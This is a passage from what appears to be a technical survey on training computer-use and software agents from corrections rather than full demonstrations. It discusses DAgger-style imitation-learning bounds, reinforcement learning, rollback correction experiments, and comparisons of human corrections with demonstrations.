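Suppose steps that use sorting menus make up 2% of all steps, and the agent gets half of them wrong but only 2% of the other steps. Sorting menus will account for about a third of the corrections. These corrections are useful for the current agent, but a later agent might handle sorting menus well and fail at calendars. About a third of the old corrections would then be of little use to it.

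The selection can also create a misleading pattern. If the agent's typical mistake is to press the highlighted button in a dialog, then the right answer in almost every corrected dialog is some other button. An agent trained mainly on those corrections could learn to avoid highlighted buttons even in the many cases where pressing them is right. It would then get worse at ordinary tasks even though every label in its training data was correct.

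In the best-known test of this concern, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to write questions either in the usual way or adversarially, by trying to fool a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets, but worse on a varied collection of datasets from other sources.

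That supports the distortion argument, but the two situations differ. The question writers deliberately searched for a model's weak points, which may have led them to unusual questions. The ordinary tasks that an agent fails at are also a biased sample, but people still want them done.

Later work suggests that the damage depends on how long the collection continues. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran 20 rounds and kept improving the model that people were trying to fool. The task was to judge whether one text follows from another. Models trained on the resulting data made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test set than models trained on ordinary data. The model's weaknesses change as it improves, so many rounds cover more of the task than one round does. The study used only a small set of source paragraphs, which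 made broad coverage easier than it would be across hundreds of apps.

Some evidence also suggests that data collected from one model's errors remains useful for a later model. In *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues trained the RoBERTa model on questions that had fooled a much weaker system. It then scored 39.9 out of 100 on questions it couldn't answer after ordinary training. Training it instead on questions that had fooled RoBERTa itself raised the score only to 41.0.

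The evidence on agents is more indirect but supports the same conclusion. When Mandlekar and colleagues trained their weighted method on takeovers collected from HG-DAgger's robots, it did as well on threading as with its own data and about two points worse on the coffee task. Both methods' robots had the same kind of network and the same starting demonstrations, so they probably made similar mistakes. Bu and colleagues' recovery examples came from the errors of three other agents and still helped the one they trained. Neither result rules out harm to ordinary tasks, which is a good reason to keep ordinary demonstrations in the training data.

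### What reinforcement learning leaves for corrections

In recent recipes, training on corrections is an early stage. Xiaomi's agent learns first from labels, then from rewards for single responses, and finally from rewards for whole runs. ByteDance trains its agent in a cycle. After reinforcement learning, the improved agent generates new runs and supplies the suggestions for live override. Successful runs join the data for the next round of supervised training, and weaker ones go into an earlier stage of broad pre-training.

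In the last round, reinforcement learning raised UI-TARS-2 from 83.7% to 88.2% on a benchmark of web tasks, from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld, and from 64.6% to 73.3% on a phone benchmark. Although most of the practice tasks were in the browser, the skills carried over to other devices. The scores before reinforcement learning don't measure the value of human labels alone, because by then the agent had also learned from runs that earlier versions generated.

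Reinforcement learning can teach recovery without a person, since the agent sees what its own mistakes lead to. But it needs the agent to succeed occasionally. In the stage that rewards single responses, Xiaomi's agent answers the same step several times. A response earns 1 if it passes every check, and −0.5 or −1 if it fails one. Training then uses each reward's distance from the group's average:

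$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

If every response in a group gets the same reward, there is nothing to compare, and the software discards the group. Suppose the right action is to tap "Price: low to high", and the agent does this with a probability of 1%. A group of eight responses then has only an 8% chance of including a right one. If training on a correction raises the agent's probability to 30%, the group's chance rises to 94%, and reinforcement learning can raise the agent's probability further. Corrections are therefore most valuable for actions the agent almost never tries.

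An agent can sometimes find such actions through practice alone. UI-TARS-2 scored 0 on the puzzle game Free-the-key before reinforcement learning and 0.7 afterwards, though people average 5.5.

Corrections can also supply information that the reward lacks. For open-ended web tasks, UI-TARS-2 judged its own runs during training. On 300 runs labelled by people, this judge had an F1 score of 83.8 and too often accepted failed runs. ByteDance's team found that training worked anyway, probably because many steps in those failed runs were correct. But if the judge consistently accepts orders for the wrong shoe size, more training will reinforce the mistake, and the agent will need a correction from someone who checks the size.

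## What theory says about the number of labels needed

Theorists study how many corrections a developer needs to collect by proving limits on how much worse than its teacher an agent can be after learning from a given amount of data. The oldest results describe how mistakes add up over a run.

### From one mistake to a bound

Suppose each step of a run costs between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator's runs cost nothing. The gap, $G$, is the agent's expected cost per run minus the demonstrator's. For a cloned agent, the worst-case growth with the square of the run's length is a result from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, and it follows in four steps:

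1. Until its first mistake, the agent visits only states that the demonstrator would have visited. Let $e_t$ be its chance of choosing a wrong action at step $t$ in those states, and let $e$ be the average of $e_t$ over the $T$ steps.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$.
3. After that mistake, the training data guarantee nothing. At worst, every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most $T$.
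4. Summing over all steps gives $G \le \sum_t e_t\,T = T^2 e$.

With $T = 50$ and $e = 0.01$, the bound is 25, half the highest possible cost of a run. An agent can reach this bound if it errs at the first step in half of its runs, never recovers in those runs, and makes no errors in the others. Its average error rate is still 1%, but half of its runs have a cost of 50 each. If the errors are spread evenly across steps and the agent still never recovers, the expected cost is about 11.

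The linear bound needs a measure of how much damage one mistake does. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine that the agent performs the first $t$ steps and the expert performs the rest. Letting the agent perform one more step adds at most $u$ if it errs there, and nothing if it doesn't. Repeating this until the agent performs the whole run gives

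$$G \le u\,T\,e'$$

where $e'$ is the agent's error rate in the states it reaches itself. With $u = 1$ and $e' = 0.01$, the bound is 0.5 instead of 25.

The two error rates are measured on different states, so the comparison is not fully direct. The linear bound also holds for a cloned agent, but that agent's $e'$ might be 0.2 even if its $e$ is 0.01, which would raise the bound to 10. Unlike cloning, DAgger controls $e'$, because it trains the agent on the states the agent visits.

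The advantage also disappears if mistakes are irreversible. The shopping agent loses only a step or two if it opens the photo page by mistake, but nobody can undo a payment. Because $u$ is the maximum over all the states the agent can reach, a single payment button can raise $u$ to about $T$ and make the bound quadratic again. Many mistakes seem recoverable, though. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026), a teacher model took over late in a student agent's runs, where the two disagreed most, and still did better than the student in every environment.

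DAgger's full guarantee is that, after roughly $uT$ rounds, at least one of its learners has a gap of at most $uTe_N$ plus a constant that could itself exceed 0.5. Here $e_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy (a rule for choosing actions) could have achieved on all the states collected. The proof assumes unlimited runs in every round and a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which large neural networks don't have. With only a few runs per round, the guarantee needs on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds. For $u = 1$ and $T = 50$, that is 2,500 runs and 125,000 labels, ignoring constant factors, although Ross and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis might show that about $T$ rounds are enough. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cautions that these bounds don't guarantee performance with a finite amount of data.

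These are worst-case bounds, so a cloned agent may do much better than $T^2e$. Li, Qiang and colleagues cite the improvement from quadratic to linear as a reason to use DAgger for language-model agents. However, the bounds concern which states receive labels and don't establish how few labels are enough.

### When interaction reduces the number of runs

A bound in terms of $e$ doesn't tell a developer how much data it takes to make $e$ small. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, answered this for problems with a limited number of states, $|\mathcal{S}|$. They write $\mu$ for the same kind of recoverability as $u$, measured in lost reward. For $n$ runs, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the worst-case gaps are

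$$G_{\text{offline}} \approx \frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,T^2}{n}, \qquad G_{\text{interactive}} \approx \frac{\mu\,|\mathcal{S}|\,T}{n}$$

The offline learner receives only finished demonstrations, while the interactive learner can ask for the expert's action in any state it visits. With 100 states, 50 steps and $\mu = 1$, reducing the gap to 1 takes about 250,000 runs offline and 5,000 with interaction.

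The proof uses a bad state that the demonstrator never visits, where only one of at least $T$ actions leads out. An offline learner can only guess which action is right, while an interactive learner can request a label when it reaches the state. The photo page is a small example of such a state.

However, this result allows the expert to follow an unrelated rule at each step, so learning what to do at step 3 doesn't help at step 4. But language-model agents use the same parameters throughout a run. Rajaraman and colleagues found that when the expert applies the same linear rule at every step, a suitable offline learner's gap grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. Each demonstration then provides $T$ examples of that rule, which can reduce the error rate by a factor of $T$.

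Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, extended this to general classes of policies and to ordinary behaviour cloning with log loss, the loss that most language models already use. If the expert always chooses the same action in the same state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$G \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$R$ is the highest total reward a run can earn, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the run, $T$, doesn't appear in the bound. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, $R = 1$. With a million possible policies, $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,400 demonstrations, the agent's success rate is then at most 10 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether tasks take five steps or 500. If every step can earn a reward of 1, $R = T$ and the bound is linear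 in $T$.

Foster and colleagues avoid the quadratic growth by counting runs in which the agent ever disagrees with the expert, instead of counting wrong steps. A run without disagreement loses nothing, and any other run loses at most $R$. The chance of a disagreement is the same whether the agent or the expert is acting, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. Training with log loss keeps this chance low, so the agent would rarely open the photo page, though it still wouldn't know how to leave it.

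They also proved that, under their conditions, interaction has no guaranteed worst-case advantage. For any learner, with or without interaction, there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where the gap is at least a constant times $T/n$, even if each mistake adds at most 1 to the gap. This doesn't contradict Rajaraman and colleagues' result, because that result concerns experts whose rule can change from step to step.

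### The conditions behind the log-loss result

The main condition is that the learner's policies include the expert's, which theorists call realizability. The complexity of those policies, $\log|\Pi|$, also must not grow with the length of the run. Foster and colleagues tested their prediction with learners that had the same network design as the expert. The gap did not increase significantly in longer runs of a simulated walking task and an Atari game, but it did in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings needed a more complex expert. Long software tasks may be more like the bracket task, since an agent has more to keep track of when it compares prices across five shops than when it visits one.

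Human demonstrators also don't always choose the same action in the same situation. When the expert varies, the bound generally shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ term depends on how much the expert's choices affect the outcome, so variation between two equally good ways of closing a popup, for example, adds nothing to it.

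Realizability, the assumption that the learner can represent the expert, is harder to defend, because a person may know the user's usual shoe size without looking it up, while the agent sees only the screen. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that when this assumption fails, the penalty for the mismatch can grow in proportion to $T$, and that efficient offline algorithms can't do much better in the worst case. It leaves open whether interaction could avoid this.

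Interaction can help with some kinds of mismatch. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which the expert's first action follows a complicated pattern, but any mistake there is easy to correct at the second step. An offline learner has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can learn just the correction, which takes only a few runs. Similarly, a shopping agent might not need to predict which of several menus a person would open first, as long as it could continue from each.

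*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this result. Its interactive algorithm only needs to be able to represent the expert's value function, which gives the expected reward if the expert continues after a given action. It doesn't need to be able to copy the expert's policy. The paper proves that no offline learner can rely on this weaker condition alone. The method also outperformed DAgger in experiments, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The benefit therefore comes from combining interaction with value estimates, and corrections alone may not provide it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that few labels are enough, because its upper bound on the number of queries grows with the fifth power of the run's length.

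### Paying per labelled state

Foster and colleagues count whole runs, each with a label at every step. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, lets the agent perform a run, picks one visited state at random, asks for the expert's action there and updates the agent. After $N$ such labels, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

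$$G \le \mu T\,\frac{\log|\Pi| + 2\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

The theorem assumes a consistent expert whose policy the learner can represent, as in the main log-loss result.

A label requested during a run usually costs more than a step of an ordinary demonstration, because the expert has to understand an unfamiliar situation. If it costs $C$ times as much, the price of $N$ labels also buys $CN/T$ demonstrations, for which the cloning bound is about $RT\log|\Pi|/(CN)$. STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee if

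$$C \ll \frac{R}{\mu}$$

Suppose a 50-step run can earn 50 points and one mistake loses at most two. Then $R/\mu$ is 25, and a label can be worth buying even if it costs several times as much as a demonstrated step. If only completing the task earns a point and a single mistake can make that impossible, $R/\mu$ is 1. Since $C$ is at least 1, the guarantee then gives no reason to prefer interaction. Tracing a failed run back to its first key error could also make $C$ large.

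Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots, with trained programs as experts. On several, it matched or outperformed behaviour cloning with half as many labels, though its advantage was smaller on the easier tasks. STAGGER chose states at random rather than looking for errors, so the experiment supports labelling fewer steps per run, but not any particular way of finding faulty steps.

Their second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, starts with demonstrations, which is closer to how developers collect corrections. It discards every policy that contradicts the demonstrations and uses interactive labels to choose among the rest. Its guarantee is about as good as the better of the guarantees for demonstrations alone and interactive labels alone, except that the logarithmic term may be worse.

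In some problems, combining demonstrations with interactive labels works much better than using either alone. Li and Zhang describe one with a narrow path along a cliff, a safe slope beside it, and a rest area that an agent reaches by making a mistake on the slope. The demonstrator never visits the rest area, so a cloned agent gets stuck there unless it has seen almost all of the slope. An agent that learns only by asking keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned the path. WARM-STAGGER learns the path from demonstrations and then asks what to do in the rest area. With $S$ states, it needs about $S/T$ demonstrations and a small, fixed number of interactive labels. Cloning can still do badly after a number of demonstrations proportional to $S$, and STAGGER after a number of labels proportional to $ST$. The example explains why a developer might demonstrate the normal route first and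 then ask for labels in the places that only the agent reaches, but Li and Zhang built it to show this difference, so it doesn't indicate how often such savings occur.

### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, let the learner decide at each step whether to ask. It calculates its margin, which is the difference in probability between its best and second-best actions. It also calculates $\Delta(s)$, the furthest that any model still consistent with the earlier labels could be from its current scores. The gate is

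$$g(s) = \mathbb{1}[\,\text{Margin}(s) \le 2\gamma\,\Delta(s)\,]$$

where $\gamma$ depends on how the model turns scores into probabilities and is 1 in the simplest case. Suppose the shopping agent gives "Price: low to high" a probability of 0.7 and "Most popular" 0.2, so the margin is 0.5. If $\Delta(s)$ is 0.3, the threshold is 0.6 and the agent asks. Once further labels have reduced $\Delta(s)$ to 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 and it acts alone, because no model that fits the evidence would choose differently.

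Their main theorem limits both the total reward lost over $n$ runs and the number of questions. Without constants and logarithms, the limits are

$$\text{Loss} \lesssim T\sum_{h=1}^{T} n_{\varepsilon,h} + \frac{T}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{h=1}^{T} \text{Reg}_h$$

$$\text{Questions} \lesssim T\sum_{h=1}^{T} n_{\varepsilon,h} + \frac{T}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{h=1}^{T} \text{Reg}_h\,\mathfrak{E}_h$$

Here $n_{\varepsilon,h}$ is the number of runs in which an ideal agent would reach a state at step $h$ where the expert's margin is $\varepsilon$ or less. $\text{Reg}_h$ measures the prediction error the learner accumulates at that step, and is about $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ for $|\mathcal{F}|$ candidate models. The eluder dimension, $\mathfrak{E}_h$, is roughly the length of the longest series of states in which the answer for each state is not determined by the answers for the ones before it.

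If the expert is always clear about the right action, the first term disappears for a small enough $\varepsilon$. With a limited set of models, the number of questions then stays almost constant however many runs the agent performs. But that constant can be large. With $T = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\log|\mathcal{F}| = 10$ and an eluder dimension of 20, the limit is 80,000 questions, as many as labelling every step of 8,000 runs. In a simple pole-balancing simulation, the algorithm performed as well as learners that asked at every step, with far fewer questions, so the limit can be very pessimistic.

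No other rule can guarantee few questions in every problem. For the simpler case of separate decisions, Sekhari and colleagues constructed a set of models in which any learner that asks fewer than $\sqrt{n}$ questions in $n$ rounds makes extra mistakes, whose number grows with $\sqrt{n}$. The number of questions saved depends on how much one answer reveals about other states.

Their expert can also give wrong answers at random, which makes the advantage of interaction much larger. They describe a problem in which an offline learner needs on the order of $2^T$ noisy demonstrations, or about a million for a 20-step task. This doesn't contradict the log-loss result, which compares the agent with the demonstrator's actual behaviour, including mistakes. Sekhari and colleagues instead compare it with an ideal expert that always takes the real expert's most probable action. *Behavior Cloning is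 Not All You Need* (2026) proves that, with a noisy expert, the number of runs an interactive learner needs can still grow in proportion to $T$.

### Overlooked errors and the cost of watching

In all these models, the expert answers whenever the learner asks, and nobody has to notice first that something is wrong. Random slips average out over many labels, but someone who never checks the shoe size will approve the wrong one every time. Sekhari and colleagues' gate wouldn't catch this error either. The guarantee that it can safely skip confident steps depends on the assumption that one of the candidate models describes the expert correctly. An agent that has confidently learned to tap the rightmost icon may break that assumption.

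The models also leave out the time a person spends watching steps that need no label. Li and Zhang count only the labels, not the agent's runs, and leave the effort of human interventions to future work. Suppose an agent errs in 50 of 1,000 steps, and each correction takes as long as demonstrating five steps. By their accounting, the total is the time it takes to demonstrate 250 steps. If a person has to watch every step, and watching takes a third as long as demonstrating, that adds the equivalent of another 333 demonstrated steps.

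## Measured data efficiency in software agents

Theory gives conditions under which a label on one of the agent's own states is more useful than another demonstrated step, but only experiments can show how much more. Almost all such experiments on software agents use a stronger model as the teacher, because a model can label thousands of steps overnight. *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026) is the most direct test of correcting only the steps that go wrong.

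### Act, review, roll back

The method, rollback correction for short, lets the agent work ahead for a few steps before the teacher checks them:

1. The agent takes up to $K$ steps on its own. The researchers usually set $K = 3$.
2. A teacher model reviews these steps. It receives the instruction, the screen before each action, the agent's stated reasoning and the final screen. It either accepts all the steps or names the first harmful one.
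3. If the teacher accepts, the steps stay in the run and the agent continues.
4. If the teacher rejects step $j$, the software keeps the steps before it and discards the rest. It then resets the environment and replays the actions it kept.
5. The teacher receives the restored screen and the reason for the rejection, and supplies one corrected action. The software performs this action, records $(x, h_j, a_j^{*})$ as a correction, and returns control to the agent.
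6. At the end of the run, a program checks whether the task is complete.

Suppose the shopping agent opens the sorting menu, taps "Most popular" and opens the first pair of shoes. The teacher marks the second step as the mistake, the software returns to the open menu, and the teacher taps "Price: low to high". As with live override, the agent's later errors appear in the same run. The agent learns from the label to avoid the wrong list, but not how to get back if it ends up there.

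The teacher's instructions tell it to accept unusual routes and doubtful cases, and to reject only objective harm, such as opening the wrong page, repeating a useless action or falsely reporting success. The software can also keep a rejected branch as a separate run and let the agent finish it, in case it leads to a solution.

A final filter removes successful runs with more than 60 steps, four repeated actions or six corrections. It groups the rest by length, main type of action and number of corrections, and keeps at most three runs per group for each task. This stops near-copies of the shortest solution from filling the training set.

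### What the trained agent gained

The main test was WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark that uses a program to check the result of each task in generated web apps. The researchers compared rollback correction with two other ways of using a teacher. One switches from the agent to an expert at a random point. The other follows LEAP, an earlier method in which a teacher with extra information corrects a run after it ends, using about one query per step. The table shows success rates on WebArena-Infinity and WebArena-Lite, a second web benchmark.

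| Method | WebArena-Infinity | WebArena-Lite | Teacher queries per task (Infinity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8% | 15.2% | none |
| Expert demonstrations | 25.3% | 20.5% | none |
| Random switch to an expert | 20.4% | 17.0% | 10.1 |
| LEAP-style correction of every step | 31.8% | 26.8% | 27.4 |
| Demonstrations and rollback data | 35.0% | 24.0% | none when tested |
| Agent with the teacher's help, during collection | 42.5% | 36.0% | 12.0 |

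The trained agent had a 35.0% success rate working alone. The 12.0 queries were made during the collection runs, in which the teacher stepped in and the success rate was 42.5%.

On WebArena-Lite, the trained agent did worse than LEAP-style correction, but the results may not be comparable. In the LEAP-style results, the average run length equals the number of teacher queries to two decimal places on both benchmarks, which suggests that both were measured in runs with a teacher. If the success rates also come from such runs, they should be compared with 42.5% and 36.0%, and rollback correction did better on both benchmarks.

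Compared with demonstrations alone, rollback data barely changed success on easy tasks (66.9% to 67.3%), but raised it from 42.3% to 56.2% on medium tasks and from 11.5% to 22.3% on hard ones. Covariate shift would produce this pattern, because harder tasks take more steps and early mistakes have more time to compound.

However, the agent may have been trained on the tasks used to test it. The paper doesn't describe a separate training set, and the collection runs' success rates at each difficulty average 42.5% when weighted by the test's mix of 260 easy, 260 medium and 1,100 hard tasks. The gains on other benchmarks are therefore better evidence. They were 3.5 points on WebArena-Lite and 12.9 points on part of OSWorld, where success rose from 27.2% to 40.2%.

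It is also unclear how much the corrections themselves contributed. Of the 9,183 training examples, 1,301 (14.2%) came from the teacher's interventions, and the other 7,882 were the agent's own accepted actions. Training on those successful runs may have helped by itself, and more expert demonstrations might have helped too. The researchers didn't compare against an equal number of examples of either kind.

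The number of queries is also uncertain, because a more detailed log of the collection lists 41,252 queries for 1,488 completed tasks. That is 27.7 per task, about as many as LEAP-style correction used, instead of 12.0. The log may include queries from runs that timed out or from the extra branches, but this is a guess.

The same log lists 17,552 interventions, about 13 times as many as the training set contains. If the log and the training set cover the same collection, most of the teacher's corrections were not used to train the agent. Discarding them would waste only computing time if the teacher were a model, but it would waste most of the annotators' work if people had made the corrections.

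The agent did not need steadily less help as it improved. The teacher intervened 8.5 times per task in the third round of collection and 34.8 times in the fourth, while the success rate of these assisted runs barely changed, from 37.5% to 37.8%.

### How often to review

The researchers varied $K$ on tasks from three apps, modelled on Gmail, GitLab and the project-tracking tool Linear.

| Steps between reviews | Success with help | Reviews | Corrections | Total queries |
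|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6% | 2,603 | 721 | 3,324 |
| 3 | 51.9% | 1,744 | 785 | 2,529 |
| 5 | 50.6% | 1,708 | 881 | 2,589 |
| 7 | 50.6% | 1,227 | 604 | 1,831 |

Reviewing every three steps took 24% fewer queries than reviewing every step, and more runs succeeded. The reviews happen only during collection, so these success rates measure how well the teacher rescued runs, not the quality of the training data each interval produces.

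All of the saving came from the Gmail tasks, where queries fell from 1,434 to 565 and the success rate stayed at 65.0%. In the other two apps, queries rose slightly, although the success rate also rose, by 6.5 and 9.2 points. The saving was also entirely in reviews, since the teacher made 64 more corrections at $K = 3$ than at $K = 1$.

For a human teacher, this saving could turn into extra work. Each review at $K = 3$ covers up to three steps, so 1,744 reviews could require inspecting up to 5,232 steps, twice the number at $K = 1$. A person might look through three screenshots faster than they could handle three separate requests, but the time per step would have to fall by half for the total time to match that at $K = 1$.

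### One handover or many

Random switching did worse than plain demonstrations in the rollback experiment, but the method it imitates has had better results elsewhere. In On-policy Expert Corrections, Lauffer and colleagues let a student model work on a programming task until a random turn between 0 and 30. An expert model then finishes the task without being told that another model started it. They keep only runs that pass the task's software tests and train only on the expert's turns.

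The larger student model initially solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Training on 2,000 full expert runs raised this to 34.4%, and training on 3,000 raised it to 36.0%. Training on a mixture of 961 full expert runs and 961 runs in which the expert took over from the student partway raised it to 39.0%. The expert was the same and the mixture had about as many runs as the 2,000-run set, so this is good evidence that the choice of states to label matters. The mixture probably also contained fewer expert turns, since the student performed the first part of half the runs.

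The handovers came at random, so the experiment doesn't test whether finding errors helps. The timing of the handovers made little difference. Lauffer and colleagues trained three versions of the student on equal amounts of data, with handovers in turns 0–6, 7–15 or 16–30. Their success rates were 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%, a difference of eight tasks between the lowest and the highest.

Other details of the recipe mattered more. When the larger student also trained on its own turns, its success rate dropped from 39–40% to 31.8%, although every run had passed the tests. When the researchers left in a few runs with repetitive loops, the success rate reached only 36.4%. The rollback study gives few details of how it filtered or mixed the data for its version of random switching, so that version's poor result may come from the implementation.

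Training on the student's own turns hurt performance, which seems to conflict with the results of rollback correction, where most of the labels were the agent's own actions. The difference may be that the rollback teacher had reviewed and accepted most of those actions, whereas a software test checks only the finished program, so a run can pass even after 20 pointless attempts to read the same file.

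Li, Qiang and colleagues got far more supervision by having their teacher label every state in the run. In their version of DAgger, the teacher performs every turn at first. Its share then falls by 20 percentage points per round to 60%, so the student takes at most about 40% of the turns. They compared this with several other training methods on two small students, using 466 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

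| Training method | Smaller student (4B) | Larger student (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts, teacher scores its words | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, with turns mixed throughout | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The last two rows give the most controlled comparison, because in both the teacher labelled every state and the students trained for the same number of rounds. The rows differ mainly in how the teacher and student shared control. Students solved about 12 more tasks when the two models' turns were mixed throughout the run than when there was a single handover.

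The advantage over ordinary demonstrations is harder to interpret. The students in the third row learned from 684 successful teacher runs, while DAgger collected up to 2,560 runs and kept those that ended with a valid submission, even if it failed the tests. Li, Qiang and colleagues also compared the methods with equal numbers of training samples, using the smaller student. At the largest budget, the student trained with DAgger solved 26 of 100 SWE-bench tasks, and the one trained on demonstrations solved 19. On 100 tasks held back from the training benchmark, they solved 17 and 15. DAgger did better on both sets, but by only two tasks on the second.

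Labelling every state is practical because the teacher is a model. At 40 turns per run, 2,560 runs would need about 100,000 labels. A human annotator who spent 20 seconds on each label would need roughly 570 hours, not counting the time needed to understand the code.

### When the teacher is a person

Labelling the agent's own states should also help when the teachers are human, because the training loss has the same form whoever chose the action. The warnings about repetitive runs and about training on actions nobody has approved should also apply.

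The counts of teacher queries don't carry over from models to people. A query takes a model a fairly predictable amount of computing time, but a person could answer it with one click or spend ten minutes working out what the agent has done. The single handover in On-policy Expert Corrections would be especially time-consuming, because a programmer would have to understand up to 30 turns of the agent's work and then finish the job. A rollback also leaves the annotator waiting while the software resets the app and replays the earlier steps.

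Another advantage of model teachers is that their labels include written reasoning in a form the student can imitate. A recorded click shows what a person did but not why. Xiaomi's annotators add a reason to each correction, which makes their labels more like a model's but takes time.

On the other hand, a person can correct errors that the teacher model would also make and that more queries to the model won't fix. The experiments with model teachers probably understate both the value of human corrections in such cases and the cost of collecting them.

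### Human corrections against human demonstrations

To find out whether correcting an agent is a more efficient use of people's time than demonstrating tasks, researchers would need to have people spend equal time on each, then train two otherwise identical agents, one on the corrections and one on the demonstrations. The closest experiments used drones and robots.

Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) built a simulation in which five drones defend an airport against an intruder (*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*). Eleven people first controlled the drones, and later supervised a trained agent that flew them, stepping in to change the drones' routes. Each round took about 30 to 40 minutes. The researchers collected 500 successful episodes of each kind and used them to help train new agents by reinforcement learning.

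The agents that learned from corrected episodes passed an 80% success rate within 1,000 practice episodes, while agents without examples needed several thousand. They also learned significantly faster than agents given the same number of full human demonstrations. Participants rated correcting as less frustrating, effortful and mentally demanding than controlling all the drones.

Much of this advantage may come from the agent that people were correcting. It already won about 85% of the time, compared with 64% for people flying the drones themselves. The corrected episodes therefore combined human decisions with those of a more successful pilot, and they covered a wider range of positions than either the human or the agent episodes. An agent that still fails at most of its tasks would contribute much less.

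Participants always demonstrated first and corrected second, so practice could also explain part of the difference in workload. It is also unclear how much effort went into each set. At a 64% success rate, 500 wins would take about 780 episodes, but eleven people playing 30 to 40 episodes each would produce at most 440.

A larger and more recent comparison, *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), uses imitation learning throughout. The team trained robots on eight tasks, such as hanging up a mug and preparing breakfast, then added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 runs in which an operator took over when the robot was about to fail. The extra demonstrations raised the average success rate by 32.7 percentage points, and the runs with operator corrections raised it by 68.3. In one simulated task, the extra demonstrations reduced success from 39.6% to 30.4%, while the corrections raised it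 to 90.0%.

Training used only the operator's own actions from the corrected runs, so the robots probably learned more from fewer labels. But the operators collected these runs in four rounds, with retraining in between, while the people who gave the demonstrations didn't need to respond to the robot's latest mistakes. Retraining between rounds is part of error-driven collection, but it adds training time. In the two simulated tasks, a person decided when to step in and a program performed the correction, so those results provide little evidence about human skill.

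Collecting the same number of runs can also take different amounts of work. In the virtual-reality experiments of *VR-DAgger* (2026), a run with live intervention took 17 to 21 seconds on average, while a full demonstration took less than 12. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), however, reports that corrections took much less time to collect than full runs. Whether 100 corrections take longer to collect than 100 demonstrations therefore depends on the task and the controls.

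*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared methods by the amount of human data they used. When the robot was about to fail, the operator first moved it back to a familiar position and then showed it how to complete that part of the task. As human data was added, performance improved faster with this method than with full demonstrations or corrections alone.

The operator in RaC does by hand what the software does in rollback correction, but the robot also learns from the return. For a software agent, this would mean recording the person closing the photo page as well as the tap that would have avoided it. Hu and colleagues also report using a tenth of the collection time of the previous best method, but that comparison is with other people's robots and is less controlled than those within their own experiments.

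In earlier work on mathematics, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model to judge each step of written solutions (*Let's Verify Step by Step*). For labelling, they mostly selected solutions that an existing judge had scored highly but that had wrong final answers. They estimated that this was 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions.

A large model stood in for the human labellers in the experiment behind this 2.6, so the figure is not a measured saving in human labels, though it is sometimes read as one. The experiment also trained a judge, which needs only a verdict on each step, while an agent needs to learn a better action. And the researchers had the right answers to all the problems, so they could find the failed solutions automatically. The developer of a shopping agent has no set of right answers that would show, for example, that the agent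 put the wrong size in the basket.

### Enriching a few human runs with a model

A developer can collect a small number of ordinary demonstrations and have a model add to them, instead of choosing where to spend human time. He, Jin and Liu (2025) did this for PC Agent-E, a desktop agent, in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*. Two people recorded 312 tasks in one day, at about three minutes each, for a total of less than 16 hours of work. UINav, a far smaller system, used more than ten times as many demonstrations.

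Claude 3.7 Sonnet first wrote the reasoning that might have led to each human action. It then received the screen and history at every step and proposed nine alternative actions, with reasons. The software added these actions as further labels for the same screen without performing or checking them, on the assumption that most tasks have several good solutions. The 312 runs became 27,000 training examples, about one in ten of which has a human action.

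He et al. tested the trained agent on 141 Windows tasks. The original model completed 14.9%, and training on the human runs alone raised this to 17.2%, a difference of about three tasks. With the added actions, the agent completed 36.0%, more than Claude's own 32.6%.

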